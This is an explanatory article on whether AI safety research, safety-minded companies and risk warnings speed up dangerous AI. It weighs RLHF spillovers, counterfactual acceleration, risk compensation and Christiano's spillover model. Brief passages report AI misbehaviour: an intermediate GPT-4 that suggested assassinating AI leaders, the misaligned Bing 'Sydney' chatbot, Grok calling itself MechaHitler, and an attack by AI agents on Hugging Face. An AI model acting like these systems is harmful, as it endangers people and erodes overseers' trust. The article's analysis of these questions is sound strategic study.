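# Does AI safety work speed up dangerous AI? Alignment research, safety-minded companies and the risk of backfire

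## How safety work could bring dangerous AI closer

AI safety is the effort to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, either because a system acts in ways nobody intended or because someone uses it to do great harm. Researchers, donors and company founders have taken it up in growing numbers since the mid-2010s. Many of them worry that their work could make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Their techniques can make AI systems more useful, their warnings can attract talent and money to AI, and some of them now run the companies that build the most capable systems. If the effect is large enough, safety work adds to the risk it is meant to reduce.

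Capabilities are what an AI system can do. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts a system as more capable if it performs better on some set of tasks, or if it keeps the same average performance over a wider set. The report defines alignment as the degree to which a system acts as its developer intends. Hobbhahn and Räuker, in a forum post on AI acceleration, define it more broadly, as the goals of artificial systems matching the wider goals of humanity. A system that does what a reckless company intends is aligned by the narrow definition but not the broad one. The narrow definition is more convenient here because it leaves open whether a better-aligned system makes the world safer.

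Safety work is research, funding, training and company-building meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. It is broader than alignment research and includes, for example, grants to university groups and tests for dangerous abilities. Acceleration is how much earlier a given level of capability arrives because of some action, measured in days, weeks or months. A capability spillover, which many authors call a "capabilities externality", is progress in capabilities that results from work meant to make AI safer.

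### The dispute in outline

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December as a non-profit research company that aimed to benefit humanity as a whole, without any need to earn a financial return. In 2017 a group there that included Paul Christiano, who worked under Dario Amodei, published a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly on a learned model of human preferences. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and over the following months the argument over safety work became a public dispute. Christiano (2023) defended his part in RLHF research that January in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Writers at Conjecture, an alignment start-up, answered him in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*.

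By 2026, people inside the companies were asking for a slower pace, or at least for the means to impose one. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, which train the most capable AI systems, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei published a sequel in November. He also disclosed a training delay, according to Lotz's Axios article *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

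### Why one technique has two effects

A system that does what its developer intends is more useful to that developer. Guest and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that a company builds for its own staff. If training brings the chatbot's answers closer to what the company wants, it becomes both better aligned and more useful. The same reasoning applies to public products, because developers generally want their chatbots to help customers, and customers pay for help.

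Researchers have used RLHF, the usual example, both to improve the summaries that models write and to make models more likely to decline harmful requests. Debate is similar. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a safety technique for teaching AI systems complex human goals, and in the same paper they described how it could improve accuracy in classifying images.

Alignment training can make a model both more useful and easier to misuse. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, then used a further round of RLHF to train it to be harmless. A tester with access to the version in between reported that it tried to satisfy any request, however heinous. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and supplied names. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version.

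Guest and colleagues think that public money should follow this distinction. Companies already have strong reasons to make their systems useful, so a government or foundation that pays for usefulness may only replace money a company would have spent. They would favour work with a high ratio of risk reduction to usefulness, such as training systems not to seek power, or building models with deliberate alignment failures for researchers to study. The classification is uncertain, and they report that reviewers sometimes disagreed with their examples.

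### The routes from safety work to faster progress

Guest and colleagues use the term "relative progress problem" for the possibility that alignment work advances capabilities more than it advances safeguards, which they say include alignment itself, governance measures and steps to harden society against attacks. They list it first among four ways alignment efforts could backfire, ordered roughly by how much harm they expect, though they don't attempt a rigorous ranking. They describe four mechanisms behind it. Founding companies appears in their report only as an illustration, but it works differently enough to need separate treatment.

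Safety work can bring dangerous AI closer most directly by increasing sales. RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, so users were more willing to pay OpenAI for it, and the income could help fund training of the next model. Rivals also react. After ChatGPT came out, Google's parent company Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and turned sharply towards AI products. Work that only lowers risk can have a similar effect, because developers deploy a system in more settings once they trust it to behave. More useful systems also help engineers build their successors. In 2023 Guest and colleagues could say only that this happened to some extent, but by September 2026 Amodei considered it the main cause of a drastic speed-up in AI progress since the summer.

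Insights from safety research can also help people build more capable models. Safety researchers hope to detect deception using mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internal workings to reconstruct the algorithms it has learned. In 2023, Michael Poli and colleagues wrote that their work on increasing the amount of text a model can take in at once "would not have been possible" without inspiration from that research. But Guest and colleagues doubt that such transfers matter much, because so many people are already looking for capability gains on purpose.

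Money and equipment meant for safety work may end up advancing capabilities instead. Suppose that a government sets up a large fund for trustworthy AI, and a laboratory whose real interest is in stronger models wins a grant by describing its project as trustworthy AI. Officials would struggle to prevent this, because safety and capabilities projects need much the same computing power and expertise, and reasonable people can disagree about which of the two a given project mainly serves. Guest and colleagues see the greatest danger in big programmes with vague definitions, and say that loosely sketched proposals for a "Manhattan project for AI safety" might have this result.

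Warnings about AI can raise interest in building it. Arguing that AI could be catastrophic usually requires arguing that it could be extremely powerful, and some listeners will remember mainly the power. A government may then fear being left behind. A student who reads the same warnings may train as a machine-learning engineer to work on safety, then a few years later take a job improving a company's main model. Guest and colleagues expect little extra effect from this route because AI's potential already gets so much attention. They were judging 2023, and their view applies much less to 2015, when far fewer people took the idea of very powerful AI seriously.

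Safety-minded people could also bring dangerous AI closer by founding companies to build it. According to Guest and colleagues, concern about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, though they do not try to assess how much each company has contributed to capabilities compared with safety. Such companies deliberately train more capable models, on the theory that careful developers should be among the leaders. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example of responsible practice, it induces its competitors to race as well.

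### Counterfactual acceleration

How much any of this matters depends on what would have happened without the work. Suppose a safety team publishes a training method in March that another group would have published in June. The method arrives three months early, but the field as a whole moves forward by less, because progress also depends on chips, data and many other methods, most of which arrive no sooner. If having the method early lets the field work 5% faster during those three months, then by June the field is about four and a half days ahead of where it would have been. The lead stops growing after that, because the method would have existed by then anyway.

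*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post by writers at Conjecture, argues that progress builds on earlier progress, so a slight gain early on an exponential curve has large consequences later. A critic replying to the post pointed out that exponential growth does not imply this. Suppose capability C grows in proportion to itself, dC/dt = kC, and doubles every year. A discovery that immediately raises C by 10% gives the field a gain that would otherwise have taken about 50 days. The field then reaches every later milestone about 50 days early, whether the milestone is two years away or ten. The lead stays at about 50 days even though the gap in capability widens over time.

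The writers replied that if a discovery brings in two billion dollars of extra investment now, and that investment grows at 20% a year, it will be worth far more than two billion after ten years. In effect, they claimed that a discovery can raise the growth rate k as well as the level C, which would lengthen the lead in time. A product that starts a spending race between rival companies might do this, but an incidental insight in a research paper seems unlikely to. Most of the disagreement about RLHF is over which of these it resembles.

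Researchers who play down the harm of their work by calling it inevitable also play down its benefits. If others would have found the method in June, the safety team can claim credit for only three months of whatever protection the method gives, plus anything researchers learned from having it early.

### Weighing earlier arrival against risk removed

Safety work does more good than harm if it removes more risk than it adds by making dangerous systems arrive sooner. If R is the risk removed, a is the acceleration in months, and c is the risk added by each month of earlier arrival, the condition is R > a × c.

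The formula can favour a project with a large spillover. Suppose a theoretical project cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and accelerates nothing, while an engineering project cuts it by a full point but brings dangerous systems forward by a week. If each month of earlier arrival adds 0.4 points of risk, the week adds about 0.1, so the engineering project still reduces risk by about 0.9 points overall. A funder who looked only at the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress would choose the theoretical project. That ratio is a reasonable guide to where scarce public money should go first, which is how Guest and colleagues use it, but it is not enough to judge whether a particular project is harmful.

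People dispute all three quantities. The acceleration depends partly on how much of the field works on safety, which Hobbhahn and Räuker estimate at about one paper in a hundred. Their keyword search found 533 safety papers in 2021, against at least 35,000 on AI and machine learning. They call the method crude and say safety researchers may cause more acceleration than their numbers suggest, because they are unusually interested in the most powerful systems. The harm from losing a month depends on what people would have done with it. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

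The Conjecture writers consider public acceleration towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, to be obviously bad, and they want an overwhelming case before anyone accepts it for the sake of alignment. Christiano believes that incidental progress from safety research is a small part of total progress and that RLHF was justified because work on harder alignment problems builds on it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, so it matters that careful people are among the builders. Mowshowitz agrees that those choices matter but finds Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the harms of racing outweigh the benefits. Guest and colleagues expect alignment efforts to be highly beneficial overall, provided that funders guard against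 backfire. Hobbhahn and Räuker compared positions ranging from the view that anything that hastens AGI is bad to the view that acceleration is good once alignment is solved, and could not identify one as clearly superior. Some writers in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, doubt that the comparison of benefits and harms has an answer. They hold that nobody can justify a single probability for each quantity involved, only a set of probabilities (imprecise credences), and that the total effect may be good under some of them and bad under others.

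## The case that safety work makes matters worse

Conjecture argued in February 2023 that safety researchers who speed up AI should be distrusted because early progress compounds, small contributions add up when many people make them, and people with money or prestige at stake will find excuses for building stronger systems. Other critics worry less about the pace of research than about how companies respond to safety work. If a company deploys a system more widely because researchers have made it safer, the total risk can rise. And if only careful companies adopt costly safeguards, careless ones may take the lead.

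### Whether early progress compounds

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* includes a graph in which AI capabilities grow exponentially and a small early gain makes lethal AGI arrive much sooner. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected that exponential growth doesn't work this way. He pointed out that the "small" gain in the graph brings catastrophe forward by a third to a half of the remaining time.

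Such a gain would have to be enormous. Suppose capability doubles every year and becomes lethal at about 1,000 times today's level, ten years from now. The 10% gain in the earlier example would bring that date forward by only 50 days. Bringing it forward by a third, or 40 months, would take a sudden tenfold increase in capability. Shah compared such a gain to a training method that gets GPT-3's performance from the computing power used for GPT-2.

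Another commenter suggested that the compounding claim might hold if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises with capability. It does not hold in the simplest version, dC/dt = kC². Let C start at 1 and k be 0.1 per year, so that capability becomes infinite after ten years. A 10% gain today then brings every later milestone forward by about 11 months, which is how long the field would have needed to make that gain anyway. The same percentage gain five years later, when capability has doubled, brings later milestones forward by only five and a half months. Early gains therefore save more time than late ones, but the time saved by each gain doesn't grow afterwards. This is true of any model in which the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability, including the S-curve that Conjecture mentions, because a jump moves the field to a later point on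 the same path.

The claim holds only if the gain changes the later path of progress. One possibility is a higher growth rate, which Conjecture's writers had in mind when they answered Shah. If a breakthrough draws in enough lasting investment to cut the doubling time from 12 months to 11.5, a milestone two doublings away arrives one month early and a milestone ten doublings away arrives five months early. This requires investment that would never otherwise have come. If it would have come a year later anyway, the lead stops growing after that year.

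A capability gain could also decide which kind of AI people build. Conjecture's writers argue that large, general language models were not bound to dominate the field. They think that if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn attention to the benefits of scale, researchers might have settled on something else, perhaps systems that split problems among smaller networks, which they consider safer. This kind of effect can't be measured in days of speed-up. But the example concerns landmark models that OpenAI built on purpose, and a minor by-product of safety research seems less likely to have the same influence.

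There is little evidence on which model fits. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, described unpublished work on whether progress follows a trend that depends only on time, so that an early advance has no lasting effect, or whether advances arrive at random and build on each other, so that the lead persists. In the group's data on AI and other technologies, a large advance did not seem to change the percentage rate of progress afterwards. That is consistent with a lead that neither grows nor fades, as in Shah's calculation, but the dataset was small and the commenter had done no rigorous statistics.

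### Small contributions and convenient excuses

Conjecture's writers also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon have done the same work. They say machine learning had few people at its leading edge and little market pressure before ChatGPT, so even an obvious idea could go unused. Their example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. By their account, a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread and companies began training models to use it.

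A commenter replied that the method spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, around the time of Google's PaLM, and that the delay had almost no effect on the pace of AI. Conjecture's writers defended the AI Dungeon story by citing several sources about who knew the method first. But the argument also requires that the weaker models of those years would have gained much from the method, and the writers offered no evidence of that.

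Their point about small contributions adding up is stronger. Suppose ten safety teams are close to discovering the same method, and each correctly believes that if it holds back, another will publish within a month. If all ten hold back, however, a company might need a year to find the method. Each team accelerates the field by no more than a month, but together they accelerate it by a year. The excuse works only if the people who would have done the work anyway are outside the group making the excuse, which is probably true for a method that companies want for their own products. Shah added that the excuse shows at most that the harm is small, so it could not justify work whose only result is a stronger model.

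The writers argue that people will be quicker to find arguments for capabilities work than for alignment work, because capabilities work attracts more money and prestige. Any group can also go ahead without the agreement of the others, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone. The writers compare accelerating AI to stealing, which is sometimes justified, but only on much better evidence than a plausible story.

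Shah did not recognise this picture from the two places he had worked, DeepMind's alignment team and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He thought alignment researchers mostly faced pressure in the other direction, including discomfort at contributing to a problem that could end humanity and a community that gave safety work higher status. He also thought that safety researchers had put far more effort into arguments for caution. As far as he knew, the whole case for advancing capabilities consisted of some paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and a short post by someone else. Another participant reported feeling the pull of funding and status, and using a lot of willpower to resist the wish to believe that the danger was small. Two people's testimony can't establish how common that pull is. If it is common, claims of small acceleration need more careful checking, but that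 still requires estimates of time lost and risk removed.

Later in the discussion of the post, Conjecture's writers said their main concern was people who deliberately push capabilities forward on the grounds that more dangerous systems would be more useful to study. One of their critics agreed that such deliberate work matters much more than incidental spillovers from ordinary safety research.

### A rule of minimal spillovers

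Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside propose that researchers doing ordinary safety work should aim to add as little as possible to general capabilities, and should measure whether they have succeeded. By general capabilities they mean abilities that help with almost any task, such as reasoning, planning, prediction, efficiency and following instructions.

Hendrycks accepts that the ratio of safety to capabilities is the right measure of an outcome. He objects to using it to guide decisions, because researchers have strong incentives to make models more powerful and will be tempted to exaggerate the safety benefits. Competition between companies adds to the pressure. Researchers can nearly always convince themselves that a new capability might someday help reduce risk, but they have less room for self-deception if they must report how their work affected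 a general benchmark.

Measurement can also reveal that apparent safety progress is only general progress. Image classifiers that do better on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, also tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar inputs. A team could therefore announce a gain in anomaly detection when it had only built a better classifier. Hendrycks and Woodside estimate that even a perfectly accurate classifier would reach only about 88% on the usual measure of anomaly detection, where random guessing scores 50%. They want researchers to look for methods that beat this trend. Work on adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs that an attacker designs to fool a system, shows that safety can improve without general progress, since it generally does not improve ordinary accuracy.

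Christiano objected that this definition of capabilities misses commercial value. Companies hold back products because their systems are unreliable or confidently state falsehoods, so research on robustness or honesty could increase sales and investment without raising scores on any general benchmark. Hendrycks replied that this effect is very small compared with the effect of direct work on capabilities. He added that anyone who rejects research on such grounds would also have to stop talking about AI risk in public, since that draws investment too.

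Christiano also thinks the rule sacrifices too much safety progress. He would rather have ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities progress than one of safety and none of capabilities. In the Conjecture discussion he estimated that avoiding 30% of safety topics would set safety back at least two to four times as much as cutting all safety work by 30%, partly because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

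The rule's value depends on how badly researchers misjudge their own spillovers. Suppose they underestimate the harm fivefold, so that a project that seems to add 0.1 percentage points of risk really adds 0.5. The project is still worth doing if it removes a full point of risk, but it makes matters worse if it removes only 0.3. The rule would stop it in both cases, while requiring the expected benefit to be at least five times the estimated harm would stop it only in the second. Hendrycks could answer that a biased researcher will also inflate the benefit, but a larger margin allows for some of that. Christiano has more sympathy for a narrower rule, that safety researchers should not build bigger models sooner just to study their problems. The spillover there is large, and the research can wait until such models exist.

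### When a safer system gets used more

Safety work that adds nothing to capabilities can still lead companies to deploy AI sooner and more often. The expected number of accidents is the number of deployments multiplied by the risk of each. A company that makes ten deployments, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident, can expect 0.20 accidents. If safety work halves the risk to 1% and the company responds by making 15 deployments, the expected number falls to 0.15. If it makes 25, the number rises to 0.25. With the risk per deployment halved, the company can expect more accidents than before only if it more than doubles its deployments, to above 20.

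Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) uses a simple model to show that a rational company might respond to safety improvements by taking enough extra risk to increase the overall danger.

In the model, researchers outside the company first do an amount S of safety work. The company then chooses a level of capabilities C, which covers both how powerful its system is and how widely the system is deployed. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls as C increases and rises as S increases. The company values a catastrophe at zero and survival at C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It therefore maximises (C + k)e^(−C/S). When S is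 greater than k, the company chooses C = S − k, and the probability of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is positive, that probability falls as safety work increases. The table below uses k = 1. Its last two columns show what happens if the company gains nothing from capabilities beyond C = 3.

| Safety work S | C with no limit | Chance of survival | C with a limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
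| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 40 | 39 | 38% | 3 | 93% |

When S is 1, AI is so dangerous that the company deploys nothing, and everyone survives. When S doubles from 2 to 4, each unit of capabilities becomes half as risky, but the company triples C from 1 to 3, so the total risk rises. This is sensible by the company's own standards, because its expected payoff rises from about 1.2 to about 1.9, but people who place more weight on survival than the company does are worse off.

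If there is a limit on useful capabilities, further safety work makes survival more likely again once the company has little more to gain. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. Hardly anyone would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so making them safe enough to use led to more crashes. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight, and airlines had little to gain by giving up that safety.

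Trammell doesn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI. He suggests that RLHF may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. There is good evidence of strong risk compensation in stock-car racing, but many studies of other activities have found little or none. He cautions that people may take years to adjust to a safer technology, which makes their response hard to detect.

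A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* questioned whether the model applies to AI companies. If a company is already going as fast as it can, safety work can't make it go faster. Compensation happens only where worries about safety are holding people back, and the commenter saw no such restraint in 2024. Trammell largely agreed, but expected this to change if systems came to offer enormous benefits along with large risks. The training delay that Amodei disclosed in 2026 may be an early sign of that change, if worries about safety caused it. The commenter added that much technical research shows how dangerous systems are. Such research can increase restraint, particularly among companies that would otherwise have underestimated the risk.

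Guest and colleagues describe the same danger from society's side and call it the dangerous valley. Suppose a company would gain 10 from deploying a system and lose 100 in a catastrophe. It will deploy if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. Society would gain 20 and lose 1,000, so it benefits from deployment only if the risk is below 2%. Safety work that reduces the risk from 15% to 6% leads the company to deploy, and society goes from no loss to an expected loss of 40. If further work reduces the risk to 1%, society can expect a gain of 10. The harm can occur even if the company judges the risk correctly, because the company doesn't bear other people's losses. Guest and colleagues propose licences that let regulators block a deployment, and limits on how many organisations can deploy dangerous systems.

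Companies may also misjudge the risk. In early 2023 Microsoft released a blatantly misaligned Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used RLHF to make its behaviour less alarming, and that the world may be better off because it did not. A well-behaved Bing could have given people false confidence, since the same methods might fail on more capable systems. The real chatbot's behaviour drew public attention to alignment problems without doing much harm.

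### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) extends the argument to the choice of research topics. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and they are unlikely to allow deployment until such a problem appears to be solved. They may allow deployment despite unsolved illegible problems, which are obscure or easy to overlook. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

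Suppose companies will deploy once a legible problem is solved, which will take three years, while an illegible problem will take five. They will deploy two years too early. If extra researchers solve the legible problem a year sooner, the companies will deploy three years too early. If the researchers instead convince leaders that the illegible problem is real, the companies will wait the full five years. Dai therefore considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it. He lists examples of illegible problems in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), including the concentration of power that could follow AGI and the risk that AI systems without philosophical competence will lead people into catastrophic errors.

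Commenters doubted the argument's assumption that leaders hold back deployment when they see an unsolved problem. One observed that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. If leaders deploy regardless, solving legible problems (those people can easily see) does not bring deployment forward and makes the systems safer. The same commenter worried that legible problems may also be the most urgent, so that Dai's advice would draw scarce talent into fruitless work.

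Dai's argument is most convincing for problems that block sales, such as unreliability, because companies wait for those to be solved. But companies also have reasons to solve them without outside help, so an independent researcher brings deployment forward by less than the example suggests. Solving a legible problem can also be a step towards solving an illegible one. Dai acknowledges that this was in effect Christiano's defence of RLHF, but would ask him whether there are problems that are even less legible than the ones RLHF prepares for and safer to work on.

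### Safeguards that only careful companies adopt

A different worry is that safety work slows down the wrong companies. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026), where P(doom) means the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, argues this from four premises: more capable companies improve faster than less capable ones; cautious companies develop more slowly than reckless ones; reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe; and without strong advocacy and policy work, safety research leads cautious companies to adopt more safeguards while reckless ones ignore them. It concludes that, over time, safety research without regulation gives reckless companies the lead.

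The premise that leaders pull ahead rests on investment and on companies using their own models to build the next ones. The post concedes that the leading companies have so far had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Whether that lasts depends partly on the kind of safeguard. A test that delays each release by three weeks leaves a company about three weeks behind, provided it can keep developing during the test. A safeguard that permanently uses 10% of a company's research capacity lowers its growth rate. If a reckless rival doubles its capabilities every year and speed is proportional to research capacity, the cautious company will be nearly five months behind after four years. The author is least confident in the premise that caution slows a company down. To support it, the post cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which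 it says stops federal contractors from using the company's products.

Even if all four premises hold, risk does not necessarily rise. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a cautious company will be in the lead when AI becomes dangerous, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it leads and 30% if a reckless company leads. The total risk is 18%. Now suppose that new safeguards cut the cautious company's risk to 5%. If they also reduce its chance of leading to 50%, the total falls to 17.5%. If they reduce it to 40%, the total rises to 20%. But if the reckless company adopts enough of the research to cut its own risk to 25%, the total falls to 17% even when the cautious company's chance of leading is 40%.

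The argument therefore depends on how much safety work reckless companies adopt. They have little reason to run expensive tests that their customers never see, but good reason to copy a training method that makes their products more reliable, as they did with RLHF. This makes the objections to safety work hard to combine. If a technique makes systems more useful, it may speed up AI, but careless companies will want it too and careful ones lose nothing by adopting it. If it only makes development slower, careful companies may fall behind, but it does not speed up the field. A single project is therefore unlikely to do much harm in both ways, though different projects may do harm in each.

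Research can also make safeguards cheaper, so developers lose less by using them. Regulators cannot require a test that nobody has invented. The best outcome in the post depends on researchers and policymakers working together to set and enforce standards, and its author would prefer to fund more advocacy without cutting research budgets.

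## The case that the spillovers are small

Christiano agrees that people should try to slow the development of unsafe AI, and that a safety researcher choosing between two otherwise equally good projects should take the one that speeds up capabilities less. But he doesn't think a project's effect on capabilities should often decide the choice. In a comment on Conjecture's *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, he said the argument needed numbers and offered a simple model with his own guesses.

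### The A × B × C model

In Christiano's model, the harm from spillovers divided by the benefit of safety research equals A × B × C. A is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety (preventing human extinction and comparable disasters), which he guessed was 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly the work is defined. B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore spillovers when choosing projects, as a fraction of how much they would by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%. C is the harm from a month of faster capabilities divided by the benefit of a month of faster safety research, which he guessed was 10.

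The value of C depends on what other preparation is under way. If dangerous AI arrives a month early, people lose a month of every kind of preparation, including writing laws and building institutions as well as safety research. If safety research makes up a tenth of all useful preparation, losing the month does about ten times as much harm as an extra month of safety research does good.

To see why A matters, suppose a field has 100,000 AI researchers, 1,000 of whom work on safety. Each safety researcher does a thousandth of all safety research, and so moves safety forward each year by a thousandth of a year, or nearly nine hours. The same person working on capabilities would move AI forward by a hundred-thousandth of a year, or about five minutes. With B at 10%, the accidental speed-up from their safety work is half a minute. With C at 10, that half-minute does as much harm as five minutes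 of safety progress does good, so the harm is about 1% of the benefit.

This ratio is the harm from acceleration (a × c) divided by the risk removed (R). Safety research does more good than harm as long as the ratio is below 100%. C is 10 throughout the table.

| B | Ratio if A is 1% | Ratio if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

By Christiano's guesses, spillovers cancel 1% to 10% of the benefit of safety research. If B is 100%, they cancel 10% to 100% of it. If B is 1,000%, safety research breaks even at best and does ten times as much harm as good at worst.

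Christiano thinks the most substantive disagreement is over the value of B. He thinks others in the safety community put it at around 100%, and closer to 1,000% when they consider only good alignment work. If B were 100%, he would start to worry about spillovers, and if it were 1,000%, he would treat them as a major factor in choosing projects. Someone who is unsure of B across this range gets ratios on both sides of break-even.

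### Why B might be small or large

In his post on RLHF, Christiano expected safety work to cause little incidental progress because few people work on safety, they aren't trying to speed anything up, and each extra person adds less to a crowded field. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation.

He gave a similar estimate in 2023 in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillovers, he expected them to speed up progress by less than 1%. He thought even an extra 10% of people working directly on capabilities would probably speed it up by only 3%, because they would get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. The estimate fits his model, in which A × B is 1% when A is 10%. But both are one person's judgement, so their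 agreement is not extra evidence. He also has a stake in the answer, because he led the invention of RLHF, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast.

Another participant replied that some of the most valuable ideas come from safety researchers, who are unusually good at imagining AGI and at looking for designs more interesting than just larger networks. The main example was Christiano's early work on human feedback. Christiano answered that most clever ideas, whoever has them, make little difference to progress, and that the field persistently overrates them compared with spending money on larger networks. In his view, people concerned about safety sped up AI almost entirely by correcting that mistake sooner than others would have, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But they did so on purpose, and B covers only accidental effects. Anyone who counts GPT-3 as a product of safety work will therefore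 get a much larger B than Christiano, even if they agree with him about what happened.

Altman said in the interview that capabilities and alignment research are "almost the same thing", because progress on each has helped the other. If he is right, B is close to 100%. Christiano accepted that much safety work also makes systems more useful, but objected that what matters is how safe systems are when they reach a given level of capability. The weak systems of 2023 were not going to kill anyone, so making them smarter sooner did not make people safer.

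A value of 1,000% is hard to believe for safety research as a whole. If A is 10%, safety researchers would accidentally speed up AI as much as all AI researchers would by trying. If A is 1%, their side effects would speed it up by 10%. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a 2026 blog post about an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face, includes an estimate that removing any one AI company would slow progress by less than 10%, even if its staff and computing power stood idle. According to the post, it is more likely that they would go to other companies and that progress would then speed up. These judgements have no calculation behind them, but it would be strange if the by-products of 1% of researchers sped up AI more than an entire leading company does.

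The 1,000% figure seems less strange if it applies only to good alignment work, but then A has to be smaller too. If a tenth of safety researchers do all the work that helps, A is between 0.1% and 1%, and the ratio is between 10% and 100%. Setting B at 100% for all safety researchers gives the same result.

### What it costs to avoid useful topics

Christiano thought that his first calculation overstated the harm. Setting C at 10 assumes that safety research is only a tenth of everything that makes the world safer, yet the calculation treats capabilities research as everything that brings dangerous AI closer. He put its share at less than 30%, with the rest coming from more computing power, experience with products, the training of new engineers and similar trends. Multiplying by 30% lowers the ratio from 1–10% to 0.3–3%, and his own estimate was about 1%.

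He estimates that avoiding 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times worse than scaling everything down. This makes sense as a comparison with cutting the staff on every topic by 30%. It can't be a multiple of lost output, because four times 30% is 120%.

A simple calculation shows how the difference could arise. Suppose a topic's output is proportional to the number of people working on it raised to the power 0.3, which fits Christiano's guess that 10% more people would speed up capabilities by 3%. Cutting the staff on every topic by 30% then reduces total output by about 10%, since 0.7^0.3 is about 0.90. If researchers instead abandon 30% of topics and move to the others, each remaining topic has 1/0.7 times as many people. Total output then falls by about 22%, since 0.7 × (1/0.7)^0.3 is about 0.78. That is just over twice the loss from cutting staff on every topic, at the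 lower end of Christiano's range.

With A at 10%, abandoning these topics would be worthwhile only if B, the share of safety research's benefit that spillovers cancel, exceeded 22%, even if the topics had caused every spillover. That threshold is well above Christiano's figures but well below 100%, the point at which safety research as a whole would stop doing more good than harm. A researcher can therefore reject the claim that safety work is harmful overall and still have good reason to avoid some kinds of it.

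The calculation leaves out what researchers learn from the topics they would abandon. In the discussion of Altman's interview, Christiano named robustness and RLHF as examples, and said that avoiding such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. He added in his RLHF post that an alignment community that avoided every useful problem might end up doing no engineering, and would then be bad at implementing its own proposals. He compared the strategy to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. That might keep taxes down, but it would make the taxes people do pay more harmful.

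Hendrycks thinks much less would be lost because many topics have no such spillovers. His examples include transparency, honesty and the detection of trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. If researchers had to give up only 5% of topics, the loss would be about 3.5% by the same calculation, and avoiding those topics could be worthwhile even within Christiano's original range. The loss depends heavily on how many topics a rule against spillovers excludes. Such a rule would exclude a great many under Christiano's definition, which includes anything that makes products more valuable, but far fewer under Hendrycks's, which includes only general abilities.

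### Rare, large spillovers

B is an average, and a few projects may cause most of the harm, so a low B can justify safety research as a whole without justifying every project in it. If 99 of 100 equally valuable safety projects have no spillover and one speeds up capabilities ten times as much as direct work would, the average B is 10%. On Christiano's other guesses, the projects together do far more good than harm. But the ratio for the one bad project is 100% if A is 1% and 1,000% if A is 10%. Cancelling it would lose 1% of the benefit and remove all of the harm.

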